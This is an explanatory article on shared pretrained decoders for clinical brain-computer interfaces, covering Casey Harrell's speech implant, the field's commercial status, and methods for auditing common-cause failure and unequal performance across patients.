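# Shared Decoding Models in Clinical Brain-Computer Interfaces: Concentrated Failure, Demographic Bias and How to Audit for Both

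## Brain-computer interfaces, their decoders and the people who use them

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech. Most people who need one can still intend to speak or move, but the brain's signals no longer reach their muscles. Electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity, and software called a decoder maps that activity to what the person is trying to do or say.

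For most of the field's history, researchers trained each decoder only on recordings from the patient who would use it. Developers have begun to train a single model on recordings from many people and then adapt it to each patient. This could spare very ill people hours of training sessions. But a fault in the shared model can affect everyone who depends on it, and patients who differ from the people in the training recordings may get a worse decoder.

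### From electrode to voice

One of the fullest public accounts of a BCI in daily use concerns Casey Harrell, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. In summer 2023, surgeons working with a team at the University of California, Davis, placed four small grids of electrodes in the part of his left motor cortex that controls the muscles used in speech. He is a participant in BrainGate2, a long-running trial of such implants. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how signals from those electrodes become the voice that comes out of his computer.

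Each of the 256 electrodes measures voltage 30,000 times a second. Software keeps only the frequencies from 250 to 5,000 hertz, where the firing of nerve cells shows up, and reduces each electrode's signal to two numbers. One is the number of times the voltage drops below a set threshold, a rough tally of nearby cells firing. The other is the signal's power in that frequency band. Engineers call this step feature extraction, and it produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

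Those numbers go into the decoder, a neural network. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, for silence, and for a "blank" that helps to line up sounds with signals during training. A language model then searches for the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. Words appear on a screen while Harrell is still trying to say them. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences. The final text takes a median of 1.8 seconds to arrive with the newest version of the decoder. A speech synthesiser can read it aloud in a voice that matches his own from before the disease. Two other decoders use the same electrodes to move a cursor and click a mouse when he imagines moving his hand.

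The language model can correct many wrong phonemes, but the remaining mistakes tend to come out as good English. Harrell rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only "mostly correct", and a listener would have had no way to tell which part was wrong.

### Where the electrodes sit

BCIs differ widely in how close their electrodes are to the nerve cells. In electroencephalography (EEG), the electrodes sit on the scalp, which avoids surgery. However, the skull blurs the signal, so each electrode records the summed activity of a very large number of cells. EEG can support simple selections and rehabilitation exercises, but fluent speech is much harder to decode.

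Surgeons can instead open the skull and lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, or on the dura mater, the tough membrane that covers it. Recording from either place is called electrocorticography (ECoG). In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a person with ALS used six spoken commands to run computer applications through an ECoG implant, with a median accuracy of about 91%. Six commands are far too few for open conversation, but the researchers did not have to refit the decoder in three months. NEO, a Chinese implant that drives a robotic glove, has electrodes that attach to the dura, as Isaacs-Thomas explains in *ICYMI* (2026). The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device* wrongly reported that they go directly into the brain.

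The American company Synchron avoids opening the skull. Doctors pass its implant, the Stentrode, through the jugular vein in the neck into a large vein beside the motor cortex, where it expands like a heart stent and presses against the vessel wall. The wall separates the electrodes from the brain, which limits how much information they can collect, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Synchron accepted that limit and aimed first for a small number of reliable commands.

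Harrell's implants go into the cortex. Each is a Utah array, a grid of 64 silicon needles 1.5 millimetres long that sit close enough to individual cells to register their firing. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts. Intracortical electrodes have produced the fastest and most accurate decoding so far, but they require putting hardware into brain tissue. The risks of different designs are hard to compare. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the evidence for implants in the cortex, on its surface and in veins, and found small and sometimes overlapping groups of participants with incomplete long-term follow-up.

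### Calibration, drift and the one-patient decoder

Before a decoder can work, someone has to calibrate it by collecting examples of the patient's brain activity paired with known words or movements and fitting the decoder to them. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on Harrell, shows how much effort this can take. On the first day he attempted prompted speech for 30 minutes, and the system then decoded a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6% accuracy. On the second day the team expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2% after another 1.4 hours of training data. It settled at 97.5% with more data over the following months.

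A decoder's fit worsens over time. Electrodes can shift slightly against the cells around them and tissue reacts to the implant, so the recorded signals slowly stop matching those used in calibration, a change called drift. Users change too. Harrell began by voicing his words as best he could and later switched to moving his face silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50, but in tests with prompted sentences his accuracy was lower with silent speech (96.5%) than with voiced speech (over 99%).

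Card and colleagues dealt with drift by giving the network a small input layer for each day, which corrects that day's signals before they reach the rest of the network. The software also keeps training in the background as Harrell talks, and it switches to a new version only if that version does better on sentences held back for checking. With these measures, he needs between zero and twenty prompted sentences in the morning. The cursor takes longer, about nine minutes of calibration a day, down from seventeen with an older decoder. The signals were fairly steady. On three of the four arrays, the pattern of speech-related activity across the electrodes kept a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 means identical) between days more than 18 months apart.

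All the brain recordings used to train this decoder are Harrell's own. The stage that the paper calls "pretraining" used recordings from his earlier sessions. Training on one person's data made sense because no two people's electrodes end up beside the same cells, and cortical folds and damage from disease vary between people. Trials also had so few participants, often with different hardware, that there was little data to pool. The results were good, but every hour of initial training data has to come from the patient, who may tire quickly.

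### Who depends on a decoder

ALS usually takes away movement over several years, while a stroke in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, can do so in a day. Either can lead to locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but cannot speak or move, except perhaps to blink and make some eye movements. Some people lose even those movements. A spinal cord injury in the neck can paralyse the arms and legs but leave speech intact. For these people, a BCI mostly replaces the use of the hands, and they can still call for help if the decoder fails.

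Harrell's case shows how heavily a person can rely on a speech decoder. For the first nine months after surgery, he could use the system only when a researcher came to set it up. From day 281 his family and carers could set it up themselves, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days. By the end of the study he had logged about 3,800 hours of personal use, including the earlier supervised sessions, and had communicated 183,060 sentences.

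The 99% accuracy most often cited for this work comes from tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen. It corresponds to a word error rate of about 1%, which is the number of words wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words intended. In daily use, by his own strict ratings, 53% of sentences were fully correct at once, another 13% were correct after he edited them by hand, and 26% were mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so, about 14,000 sentences, were not even mostly correct. Long sentences lower the fully correct share, because a single wrong word is enough to rule one out. He still preferred the BCI to every other means of communication he had.

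Harrell averaged 56 words a minute with the BCI. Without it, he could communicate at 6.8 words a minute through an interpreter trained to understand his speech, or at 6.3 by spelling words out with a head-controlled mouse. He produced roughly 4,400 words per day of use, which would take almost eleven hours at the interpreter's pace.

Harrell could still communicate during a day without the decoder, but he would be back in the position he describes in Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*. Before the implant, he could express only "a tiny percentage" of what he wanted to and could not keep up with a conversation. He now reads to his daughter, works, and talks to his doctors through the system, and writes that he "cannot fathom" life without it. His disease is progressive, so his older methods of communicating may well be slower today than when researchers timed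 them. He does sometimes go a day without the BCI, perhaps because he is travelling, since the equipment fills a cart and cannot leave the house. He can plan for those days, but not for a failure in the middle of a medical appointment. Harrell can also still move his eyes and, a little, his neck. A user without those movements might have no other way to report a failure.

He was also the study's only participant, and Card and colleagues say they do not know how far their results carry over to other people, implant sites or conditions.

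### How many people have implants

Few people have received implanted BCIs so far. Neuralink said in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). Synchron had implanted its first-generation device in ten people by 2025. In China, about 120 people had lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month by early December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026). These counts measure slightly different things, but they total about 160 people, excluding BrainGate2 and other academic trials.

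The implants from Neuralink, Synchron and BrainGate2 are all still investigational in the United States, so no company may sell them yet and patients get them by joining a study. Neuralink is the furthest along of the companies. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company relies on when it asks for permission to sell a device.

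Synchron had not reached the same stage by June 2026, although press coverage sometimes says it had. The company had only planned a pivotal trial when Tech Times published *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) that month. Its completed American trial, COMMAND, was an early feasibility study with six participants. On 12 November Synchron stopped enrolling people in a trial of its second-generation device because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrode to the implanted electronics. The company said it had found no safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. Paradromics is at an earlier stage than Synchron. In June 2026 Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, announced the first implant in a trial of Paradromics' wireless speech device.

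China's regulator approved NEO for sale on 13 March 2026, the first such approval anywhere for an implanted BCI. It covers people aged 18 to 60 with partial paralysis from a spinal cord injury in the neck. The manufacturer, Neuracle, had tested the device on 32 patients, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). Surgeons performed the first commercial operation in July and had done 14 by 5 December. A year after surgery, about 81% of trial participants had significantly better use of their arms even without the glove, so some NEO users might keep part of the benefit if the decoder failed. Another Chinese implant, from NeuroXess, had entered a fast-track review by July, according to Qi's *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (2026).

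### Shared decoders and their two risks

A shared decoder has main parts that developers train on recordings from many people and use for many patients. The pooled recordings used for this initial training are the pretraining corpus. To fit the decoder to a new patient, developers adjust a small part called the patient adapter, often an input layer that aligns the patient's signals with the common model. Harrell's decoder, by contrast, is patient-specific. In 2025, Synchron announced a plan for Chiral, a model trained on pooled recordings, though Huxiu describes it as a roadmap and not a finished product.

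Sharing a decoder risks concentrating failures. A fault in a patient-specific decoder leaves one person without speech or movement while engineers look for the cause, but a fault in the common part of a shared decoder, or in an update to it, may affect every patient running that version within the same week. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also strains support, because a team that could help one patient in an afternoon may have to help forty, some of whom cannot phone for help.

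The other risk is unequal performance. A model trained on pooled recordings best fits the patterns that are common in them. If the pretraining corpus contains few women, few older people or few speakers of a given language, the shared part of the model may suit these patients less well, and a small adapter may not make up the difference. They could then face more errors or longer calibration than other patients with the same implant. The average over all users can still be good, especially if the affected group has only two or three people.

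## Finding out which parts of a decoder are shared between patients

The more patients use a component, the more people a fault in it can affect. An auditor can record this in a sharing map, a table with a row for each component that shows who trained it, on whose data, and how many patients use the same copy. The rows should cover the signal processing, the patient adapter, the encoder (the large network that turns brain recordings into features for predicting words or movements), any language model, and the server that sends out updates.

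A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two patients' decoders may have identical weights, or they may have different weights because the developer copied one pretrained model and then adjusted each copy. In either case, a corrupted recording in the pretraining corpus could harm both patients. If each decoder started from random weights and trained only on its own patient's recordings, a bad recording from someone else could not affect it, although a bug in shared code still could.

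An auditor can find identical files by comparing their checksums, short codes that change whenever a file's contents change. Decoders trained from the same earlier model are harder to identify, because any further training changes the checksum. To trace them, the auditor also needs the developer's training records.

### How one model can serve different brains

Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, use an imaginary recording from two nerve cells to explain the basic difficulty. One cell fires noisily when the person moves left, and the other fires noisily when the person moves right. Recordings from other people, however many, cannot show which cell is which in a new patient, so the developer needs at least a little data from that patient.

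Many shared decoders use this data to fit a patient adapter. The simplest kind is an affine layer, which mixes the incoming signals and shifts them:

x′ = Ax + b

Here x is the list of numbers recorded from the patient at one moment, such as the 512 features from Harrell's electrodes. A is a matrix, a grid of weights that sets how much each incoming number contributes to each outgoing one. The list b holds offsets that correct for differences in baseline, and x′ is the resulting input to the shared model. In the two-cell example, if a second patient's cells come in the opposite order, a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps them back, so the shared model gets the same kind of input from both patients.

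An adapter can belong to one patient or to one day of one patient's recordings, as Harrell's daily input layers do. With 512 numbers going in and 512 coming out, A has 262,144 entries, which is a lot to fit from a few sentences. Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026), in *BrainWhisperer*, reduce the burden by splitting the adapter into a monthly part and a daily part. In notation close to the formula above, it becomes:

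x′ = σ[(W + PQ)x + b_month + b_day]

W is a full matrix used for all sessions in a 30-day period. P and Q are two thin matrices whose product makes a small correction for one day, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. If P had eight columns and Q eight rows, the daily correction would take only 8,192 numbers plus the offsets. All of these weights are specific to one patient, and everything after the adapter can be shared between patients.

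The common part can learn from recordings that nobody has labelled, through masked self-supervised pretraining. The software cuts a recording into short pieces and hides some of them. The network receives what is left and produces a guess at the hidden pieces. Training then adjusts the weights to make the average squared error smaller:

L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

M is the set of hidden pieces and |M| is how many there are. For each hidden piece i, xᵢ is the real signal and x̂ᵢ is the network's guess, and the sum runs over all of M. This training doesn't require knowing what the patient was trying to do, so ordinary daily use can supply the data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, pretrain a speech decoder called BIT in this way. Each person or monkey has a separate input layer and output layer, and all of them share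 the encoder in between.

A shared model can also do without separate input layers. In *UniBCI*, Hong, Han and colleagues (2026) describe each recording in a sentence that gives the species, subject, brain region, task and session. A language model turns the sentence into numbers, and the software adds these to the signal. In this design, a wrong entry in a patient's file could act like a faulty adapter. The "on whose data" column would list macaques and mice even for a human patient, since all the pretraining data came from those animals.

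Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a common input by comparing patients directly. Two patients attempt the same words, and the software lines up their recordings in time. It then looks for a weighted sum of the first patient's signals and a weighted sum of the second patient's signals that rise and fall together as closely as possible. Formally, it chooses the weights u and v that maximise the correlation

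ρ = uᵀC₁₂v / √(uᵀC₁₁u · vᵀC₂₂v)

where C₁₂ holds the covariances between the two patients' signals, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ hold the covariances within each patient's own. The software then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Together these sums project each patient's recordings into a common space, where one decoder can train on both. The decoder is common and the projections are individual, with one catch. If a developer aligns every new patient to the same reference person, that person's recordings affect everybody's projection and need a row on the map.

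Fine-tuning, which is further training on one patient's labelled data, can undo some of this sharing. Ye and colleagues let it change every weight of their movement decoder, NDT3 (Neural Data Transformer 3). Two patients' fine-tuned decoders may therefore have no weights in common, even though both started from the same pretrained weights. In *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026) instead freeze the encoder of a model called MAPA and fit only a final linear layer, so all patients keep the same encoder.

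Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies somewhere in between. It keeps a large model's weights fixed and trains small correction matrices beside them, much like P and Q above. In one version of BIT, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the whole encoder for each participant but use LoRA on the language model that follows it. The two participants therefore have different encoders, and language models that differ only in the corrections.

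### How much pooling has helped

The published gains from pooling are largest where the patient has given little data, and they shrink quickly after that.

NDT3 is the broadest test for movement. Ye and colleagues pretrained it on about 1,750 hours (which they round up to 2,000) of brain recordings paired with movements, from more than 30 monkeys and, according to their slides, six humans. They then fine-tuned different versions on four human and four monkey datasets, with varying amounts of data. Pretraining helped on average when there was little data for the new task, but the advantage was gone by 1.5 hours of data. Harrell provided about that much on his second day, though he was training a speech decoder, which may behave differently.

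Increasing the pretraining data from 200 hours to 2,000 by adding more people's data brought no statistically significant improvement in the larger network, which has 350 million weights. In a separate test, the researchers started with 1.5 hours of data from the recording sessions of interest, mostly from one monkey. Adding 200 hours from the same monkey helped a little, but adding 200 hours from more than ten other monkeys did not.

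The order of the electrodes seems to be part of the problem. When Ye and colleagues shifted the channels in one monkey's recordings by 16 places, the animal's recordings from other days became about as unhelpful as another monkey's. A software update that renumbered the channels could plausibly harm a patient's decoder in a similar way, so signal processing needs its own row on the sharing map even though nobody trains it.

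NDT3 also failed to generalize to new movement directions. The researchers fine-tuned it on data from a monkey pushing in three of eight directions and tested it on the other five. Its predictions mostly stayed near the directions it had trained on, and pretraining improved them only slightly. A basic linear decoder, given a two-dimensional summary of the same brain activity, predicted the new directions roughly correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that making such models larger seems unlikely to solve either problem. Pretraining did make the decoder more robust in some other ways. For instance, it helped models trained on separate attempts at a task cope with a continuous stream of signals, which is closer to daily use.

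All the monkeys in the main tests were new to the model, but Ye and colleagues guarantee this for the humans only in versions with less than 2,000 hours of pretraining. The largest version's human results are therefore weaker evidence of how well it would work for a new patient.

They have also released that version's weights for anyone to use. Training it took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so other developers have a good reason to start from the released weights. Two manufacturers could therefore sell decoders built from the same weights without knowing it.

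Two participants have large public speech datasets. T12's contains 12,100 sentences recorded over four months, and T15's (Harrell's) contains 10,948 recorded over 20 months. Zhang and colleagues pretrained BIT on 98 hours of human recordings and 269 hours of monkey recordings, then fine-tuned it separately for each participant. On hidden test sentences, BIT had a word error rate of 6.35% for T12 and 4.06% for T15, compared with 9.76% and 6.67% for a standard recurrent network.

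Pooling accounts for only part of that difference, because BIT also has a newer design. Boccato and colleagues list a word error rate of 5.2% for Harrell with a version of BIT that had no pooled pretraining. So the new design and training method removed about 1.5 percentage points of error, and pretraining removed about 1.1. Other people's data may not account for all of the 1.1 points, since the pretraining corpus included both participants' own recordings.

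Pretraining helped much more with imagined speech, where a person silently thinks a sentence without trying to move. The labelled data included only 500 sentences from T12 and 712 from Harrell, with a 50-word vocabulary. Pretraining cut word errors by 39% to 45% compared with training from scratch. It also worked better than first training on the same person's attempted speech, which suggests that other participants' recordings contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that human recordings helped more than monkey recordings.

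BIT is not yet suitable for conversation because its encoder uses signals from after the moment it is decoding. The researchers could change this, but they expect doing so would lose some accuracy.

BIT's encoders are separate after fine-tuning. BrainWhisperer is closer to what a company would deploy as a shared decoder, because it uses the same main weights for both participants and only the adapters differ. Boccato and colleagues built it from Whisper, a speech-recognition model pretrained on 680,000 hours of audio. They trained one version on Harrell's data alone and another on about 18,000 sentences from both participants.

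Joint training had mixed results for Harrell. When the model produced text directly, the word error rate on the hidden test sentences fell from 10.2% to 8.7%. With an external language model, it fell from 5.9% to 5.2% on those sentences but stayed at 5.4% on a second test set. On that second set, the phoneme error rate, the equivalent measure for speech sounds, rose from 8.6% to 9.5%. Joint training may therefore have made the decoder slightly worse at reading his brain signals while its language parts compensated, so an auditor should ask for both error rates.

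Boccato and colleagues report accuracy only on Harrell's dataset, so it is unclear whether joint training helped or harmed decoding for T12, whose data also trained the shared model. The training data came from only these two people, so developers also cannot use the experiment to predict how well the model would work for a third person.

Tang and colleagues, at Duke University, did keep some participants out of pretraining. They pretrained on 27.9 hours of intracranial EEG, recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside it, from seven people watching films. MAPA's encoder receives the name of the brain region under each electrode and the electrode's position relative to others on the same array. Without this information, pooling hurt performance. The pretrained encoder scored lower than a linear decoder applied directly to the same signals.

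With the information, MAPA improved on that linear decoder for both held-out participants. It needed only about 164 labelled examples to match the linear decoder's performance with 3,500. However, all the labels came from one person and the researchers tested the decoder on other people, so the figure does not measure how much calibration a new patient would need. The performance it matched was also low. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about the film's sounds, language and images, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The linear decoder averaged 0.587 across people, and MAPA reached 0.608 with all the labels.

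The same benchmark gives reason to doubt claims about pretrained models in general. In tests on a new session or a new person, no pretrained model except MAPA beat the best network built for the task. The plain linear decoder outranked all ten published entries in the test across people. Tang and colleagues also cite two 2026 benchmark studies to support their view that pretrained models had so far improved little on decoders built for one task.

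A developer may therefore be able to get most of a shared decoder's accuracy without sharing anything. Before accepting the risks of pooling, an auditor should ask for a comparison of the shared decoder with a well-tuned patient-specific one, using the same amount of data from the same patients. The comparison should include the first days after surgery, when pooling is most likely to help.

### What Neuralink and Synchron have pooled

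At the start of October 2026, Neuralink announced that it had pretrained on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its trial participants. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, describes the result as a base model for BCIs but lists combining different participants' data among the company's future plans, so it may not be a single model trained on all participants.

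Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, writes that Neuralink used the model to look for stable patterns in thousands of hours of recordings from each participant. Most tellingly, Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that models using several people's combined data had not yet improved live use. Most likely, Neuralink pretrains an encoder for each person by the same method, and 50,000 hours is the total across all of them. None of the three writers states that each participant has separate weights, so an auditor would have to ask Neuralink.

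Neuralink can do this because its participants record so much. Social Capital, an investment firm, put their average use at 50 hours a week in January 2026, or about 2,600 hours a year. Divided among 30 participants, 50,000 hours is nearly 1,700 hours each, almost as much as the whole corpus used to train NDT3. An academic trial that sees its participant twice a week has far less data, and so more reason to use data from other people.

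The reported gain is mostly less time spent on calibration. Neuralink's participants had been calibrating for an average of about 55 minutes a week, usually in daily sessions of around ten minutes. Pretraining cut this to about ten minutes a week for some of them. According to Łysoń, some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder last calibrated about 20 months earlier.

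Six participants also set personal records for cursor control. The highest was 11.32 bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately a person selects targets. Neuralink's previous record was 10.39.

These gains probably come from having more data per person, so they are not evidence that pooling data across people works. They were also reported only for "some" participants, so an auditor would want to know how many still calibrate every day and whether those people have anything in common.

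If each participant has a separate encoder, a bad recording from one should not affect the others. But Neuralink uses the same method for all of them, so a mistake in the training code could produce many bad encoders at once. The company's longer-term aim is what Jin calls an API for the motor cortex, a common layer on which developers could build different applications. Neuralink hopes that pooling will reduce calibration to a single step or remove it altogether. Patients would share much more of such a decoder than they seem to share of the present ones.

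Synchron's pooled model is at an earlier stage. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* describes plans to move from supervised learning, which needs labelled examples, to self-supervised learning from the signals that the company's implants record. Synchron's founder and chief executive, Tom Oxley, said the company was building "a brain foundation model using generative pre-training techniques". Chiral fits this description. Until Synchron documents a deployment, a sharing map should list the model only as a planned component with no patients. The decoder that Synchron's participants use now should have its own row.

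### A worked sharing map for a speech BCI

Suppose a company has 20 patients with speech implants. Each patient starts with a decoder like Harrell's, with an encoder trained only on that person's recordings. The company then replaces the 20 encoders with one jointly trained encoder, as in BrainWhisperer, and keeps the external language models. The last two columns show how many patients use the same copy of each component before and after the change.

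| Component | Who trained it, and on what | Before: separate encoders | After: one encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | No training; the company's engineers chose the filters and the rule for setting thresholds | 20 | 20 |
| Patient adapter | The company, on that patient's recordings | 1 | 1 |
| Encoder | The company, on that patient's recordings before the change and on all 20 patients' recordings after it | 1 | 20 |
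| Word-sequence model | The company, on general English text | 20 | 20 |
| Large language model | An outside developer, on text from many sources | 20 | 20 |
| Synthetic voice | The company, on old recordings of that patient speaking | 1 | 1 |
| Update server | No training; the company runs it | 20 | 20 |

Pooling the encoder changes only one row. Four other rows, including those for both language models, were already at 20. The company could truthfully call its first system patient-specific, since no patient's brain recordings had influenced anyone else's decoder, but a fault in either language model could still affect all 20 people.

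Published speech decoders have this structure. When Zhang and colleagues compared encoders for T12 and Harrell, they followed each one with a 5-gram model, which estimates how likely each word is from the four words before it, and a large language model called OPT.

If an update accidentally removed the names of several medicines from the word list, no patient could produce those names, however clearly the encoder picked out the sounds. The system would substitute other words that fitted the sentence. A nurse might notice that one patient had said something strange, but would have no reason to suspect that 19 others had the same problem.

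Where the language model runs also affects how many patients a failure reaches. According to Boccato and colleagues, rescoring with a large word-sequence model takes about 300 gigabytes of memory and 750 milliseconds per sentence, while BrainWhisperer can produce text directly with about 2 gigabytes and 50 milliseconds. To avoid putting a very large computer in every home, a company might run the bigger model on a central server. All 20 patients would then depend on that server and their internet connections, and an outage could stop them all from speaking at once. If each home had its own copy, a broken computer would affect only one patient, although a bad update could still reach everyone.

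BrainWhisperer's direct route avoids the big server but makes the map harder to fill in. The part that reads brain signals and the part that produces words belong to one network, which the developer trains jointly on both participants' data. The "trained on" column must therefore list the pooled brain recordings, the 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper, and any corrections the developer trained for the word-producing part.

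Some cells will stay empty because the developer does not know the answer or will not disclose it. The safest entry for these is the total number of patients. For Neuralink's encoder, that would be "more than 30" until the company confirms that each participant has separate weights.

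## Estimating how many patients one fault could reach

The sharing map shows the largest number of patients that a fault in each component could affect. An auditor also needs to know how likely those patients' decoders are to fail together. The average failure rate does not measure this, because it can stay the same when a company moves from separate decoders to a shared one, even though a mass failure has become far more likely.

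### The same average, a much wider spread

Suppose a company has 200 patients, rather more than Neuralink, Synchron and the Chinese developers have combined today. After each software release, every patient's decoder has a 2% chance of failing, meaning the patient cannot use it until someone repairs it. All the inputs in this example are illustrative, because no BCI developer seems to have published failure rates of this kind.

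For N patients with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is Np, which is 4 here. Connections between the failures leave that number alone. They change the variance, which measures how far a single release tends to stray from the average:

Var(K) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

K is the number of decoders that fail, and p is the probability that any given decoder fails. The pairwise correlation r is 0 if one decoder's failure makes another's no more likely, and 1 if the decoders either all fail or all work. Each patient contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of K, and each ordered pair of patients contributes a further rp(1 − p). Two hundred patients make 39,800 ordered pairs, so even a modest correlation adds more to the variance than the patients' individual contributions do.

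With r = 0, the variance is 3.92 and the standard deviation is about 2, so nearly every release leaves between zero and eight patients with a failed decoder. With r = 0.3, the variance is 238 and the standard deviation is about 15. Because the average is still 4 and the number of failures cannot fall below zero, many releases cause few or no failures and an occasional one causes a large number. At this value of r, if one patient's decoder has failed, the chance that any other given patient's has failed rises from 2% to about 31%.

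The gap widens as more patients join. With 20 patients, a correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation only from 0.6 to 1.6. A small trial could therefore go well but reveal little about how the same system would behave with 200 patients.

### When one fault disables everyone

Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model. It splits the failure probability into a part that strikes one unit at a time and a part that strikes all of them at once:

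p = (1 − β)p + βp

Here β is the fraction of p that comes from a common cause. If β is 0.25, the common cause accounts for a quarter of the 2%, or 0.5%, so about one release in 200 disables all 200 patients. The other releases disable about three patients each, and the average over many releases is still four.

If the failures were independent, the chance of one release failing for 20 or more patients would be less than one in 100 million. With the common cause, a company that releases an update every month should expect a total failure about once in 17 years on average, and has a 26% chance of at least one in the first five years. With weekly releases, the average wait is under four years.

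When p is small, r in this model is close to β, but less drastic faults can produce the same correlation. In the beta-binomial model, each release has its own failure probability, usually near zero but sometimes high. With r at 0.25 and the same average of four failures, about one release in 16 would disable 20 or more patients, and about three in four would disable nobody. A developer could therefore see several releases in a row disable nobody and still face a large risk.

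The spread of failures matters even if the average patient loses the decoder equally often, mainly because repairs take staff time. Suppose engineers can restore ten patients a day by hand. With separate decoders, about four patients lose a day each per release, or about four patient-days. After a total failure of a shared decoder, the last ten patients wait 20 days, and all 200 lose a total of 2,100 patient-days. If this happens once every 200 releases, it adds an average of 10.5 patient-days per release to the three from ordinary failures. The total of 13.5 is more than three times the loss with separate decoders, although the failure rate is the same.

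### Estimating the correlation from patients' logs

To replace the illustrative r with a measured value, a developer needs a log for every patient that records each component's version, the time of each update and whether the decoder then failed. The developer should define failure in advance, for instance as an hour without usable output in the week after a release. Patients whose devices sent no data must be counted too, because a device whose decoder has failed may also stop sending data.

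The estimate compares how often two patients fail together with how often they would by chance:

r = (J − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

J is the share of all patient pairs, counted across all releases, in which both decoders failed. A company with 20 patients and 50 releases has 1,000 chances to fail and 9,500 pairs. If it logs 20 failures, p is 0.02. If eight of those failures followed one release and the other twelve each followed a different one, the eight form 28 pairs, so J is about 0.0029 and r is about 0.13. If the developer leaves out the release with eight failures, r drops to just below zero.

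An estimate based on a single bad week needs a wide margin of error. The developer should calculate that margin by resampling whole releases, because patients who received the same update are not independent observations. After n releases without a mass failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability of one is still about 3/n per release. Showing that the risk is below one in 200 would therefore take about 600 releases without a mass failure, or 50 years of monthly updates. Developers will have to rely mostly on deliberate tests, such as feeding a corrupted component to copies of many patients' decoders and counting how many fail.

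Comparisons between pairs of patients can also help. If patients with the same encoder fail together more often than patients who share only a server, the encoder is a likely reason. But this comparison depends on how much joint failure the analyst treats as normal. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that measured agreement between models changes with the baseline chosen for independence and with the models and test items included. A good baseline allows for hard sentences, because two patients' decoders may both get a sentence wrong when it is full of rare names. If the baseline also allowed for error-prone releases, it would hide the faults the auditor is looking for.

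### Common causes and what a patient adapter can contain

A patient adapter is the part of the decoder that differs between people. How much it protects against a shared fault depends on where the fault is.

Adapters can make a faulty update worse. If the company retrains the encoder and sends it out without refitting them, each adapter will still convert its patient's signals into the input that suited the old encoder, which may be wrong for the new one. All 200 decoders could then fail even if every file is sound on its own. Refitting the adapters would solve the problem, but some patients might have to provide new calibration data first.

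Refitting an adapter can undo some preprocessing faults. If an update doubles every voltage or renumbers the channels, the refitted adapter can halve the values or restore the order. It cannot recover information that the software has discarded, such as when a misconfigured filter removes the frequencies where nerve cells' firing shows up.

Insulin pumps have had a preprocessing fault of this kind. In 2025 Tandem Diabetes Care found that one version of its pump software misjudged the trend in a patient's glucose across a gap in the sensor data if the reading at either end of the gap was high. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85 affected pumps, and FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists another 63. With 148 pumps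 affected, Tandem could phone every customer. It told them to turn off automatic adjustment and let the pump follow its programmed schedule. A wireless BCI that fills in missing samples could have a similar fault.

An adapter can at best partly correct a blind spot in the encoder. For example, the pretraining corpus might contain almost no silent speech. If a patient's silent attempts produce a weaker version of the usual signals, the adapter may only need to amplify them. But if they produce patterns that the encoder cannot tell apart, the adapter may be unable to supply any input that helps. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), large pretrained models are more robust than smaller ones to many changes in their data but no less prone to learning misleading patterns, and models trained on the same data are likely to learn similar ones.

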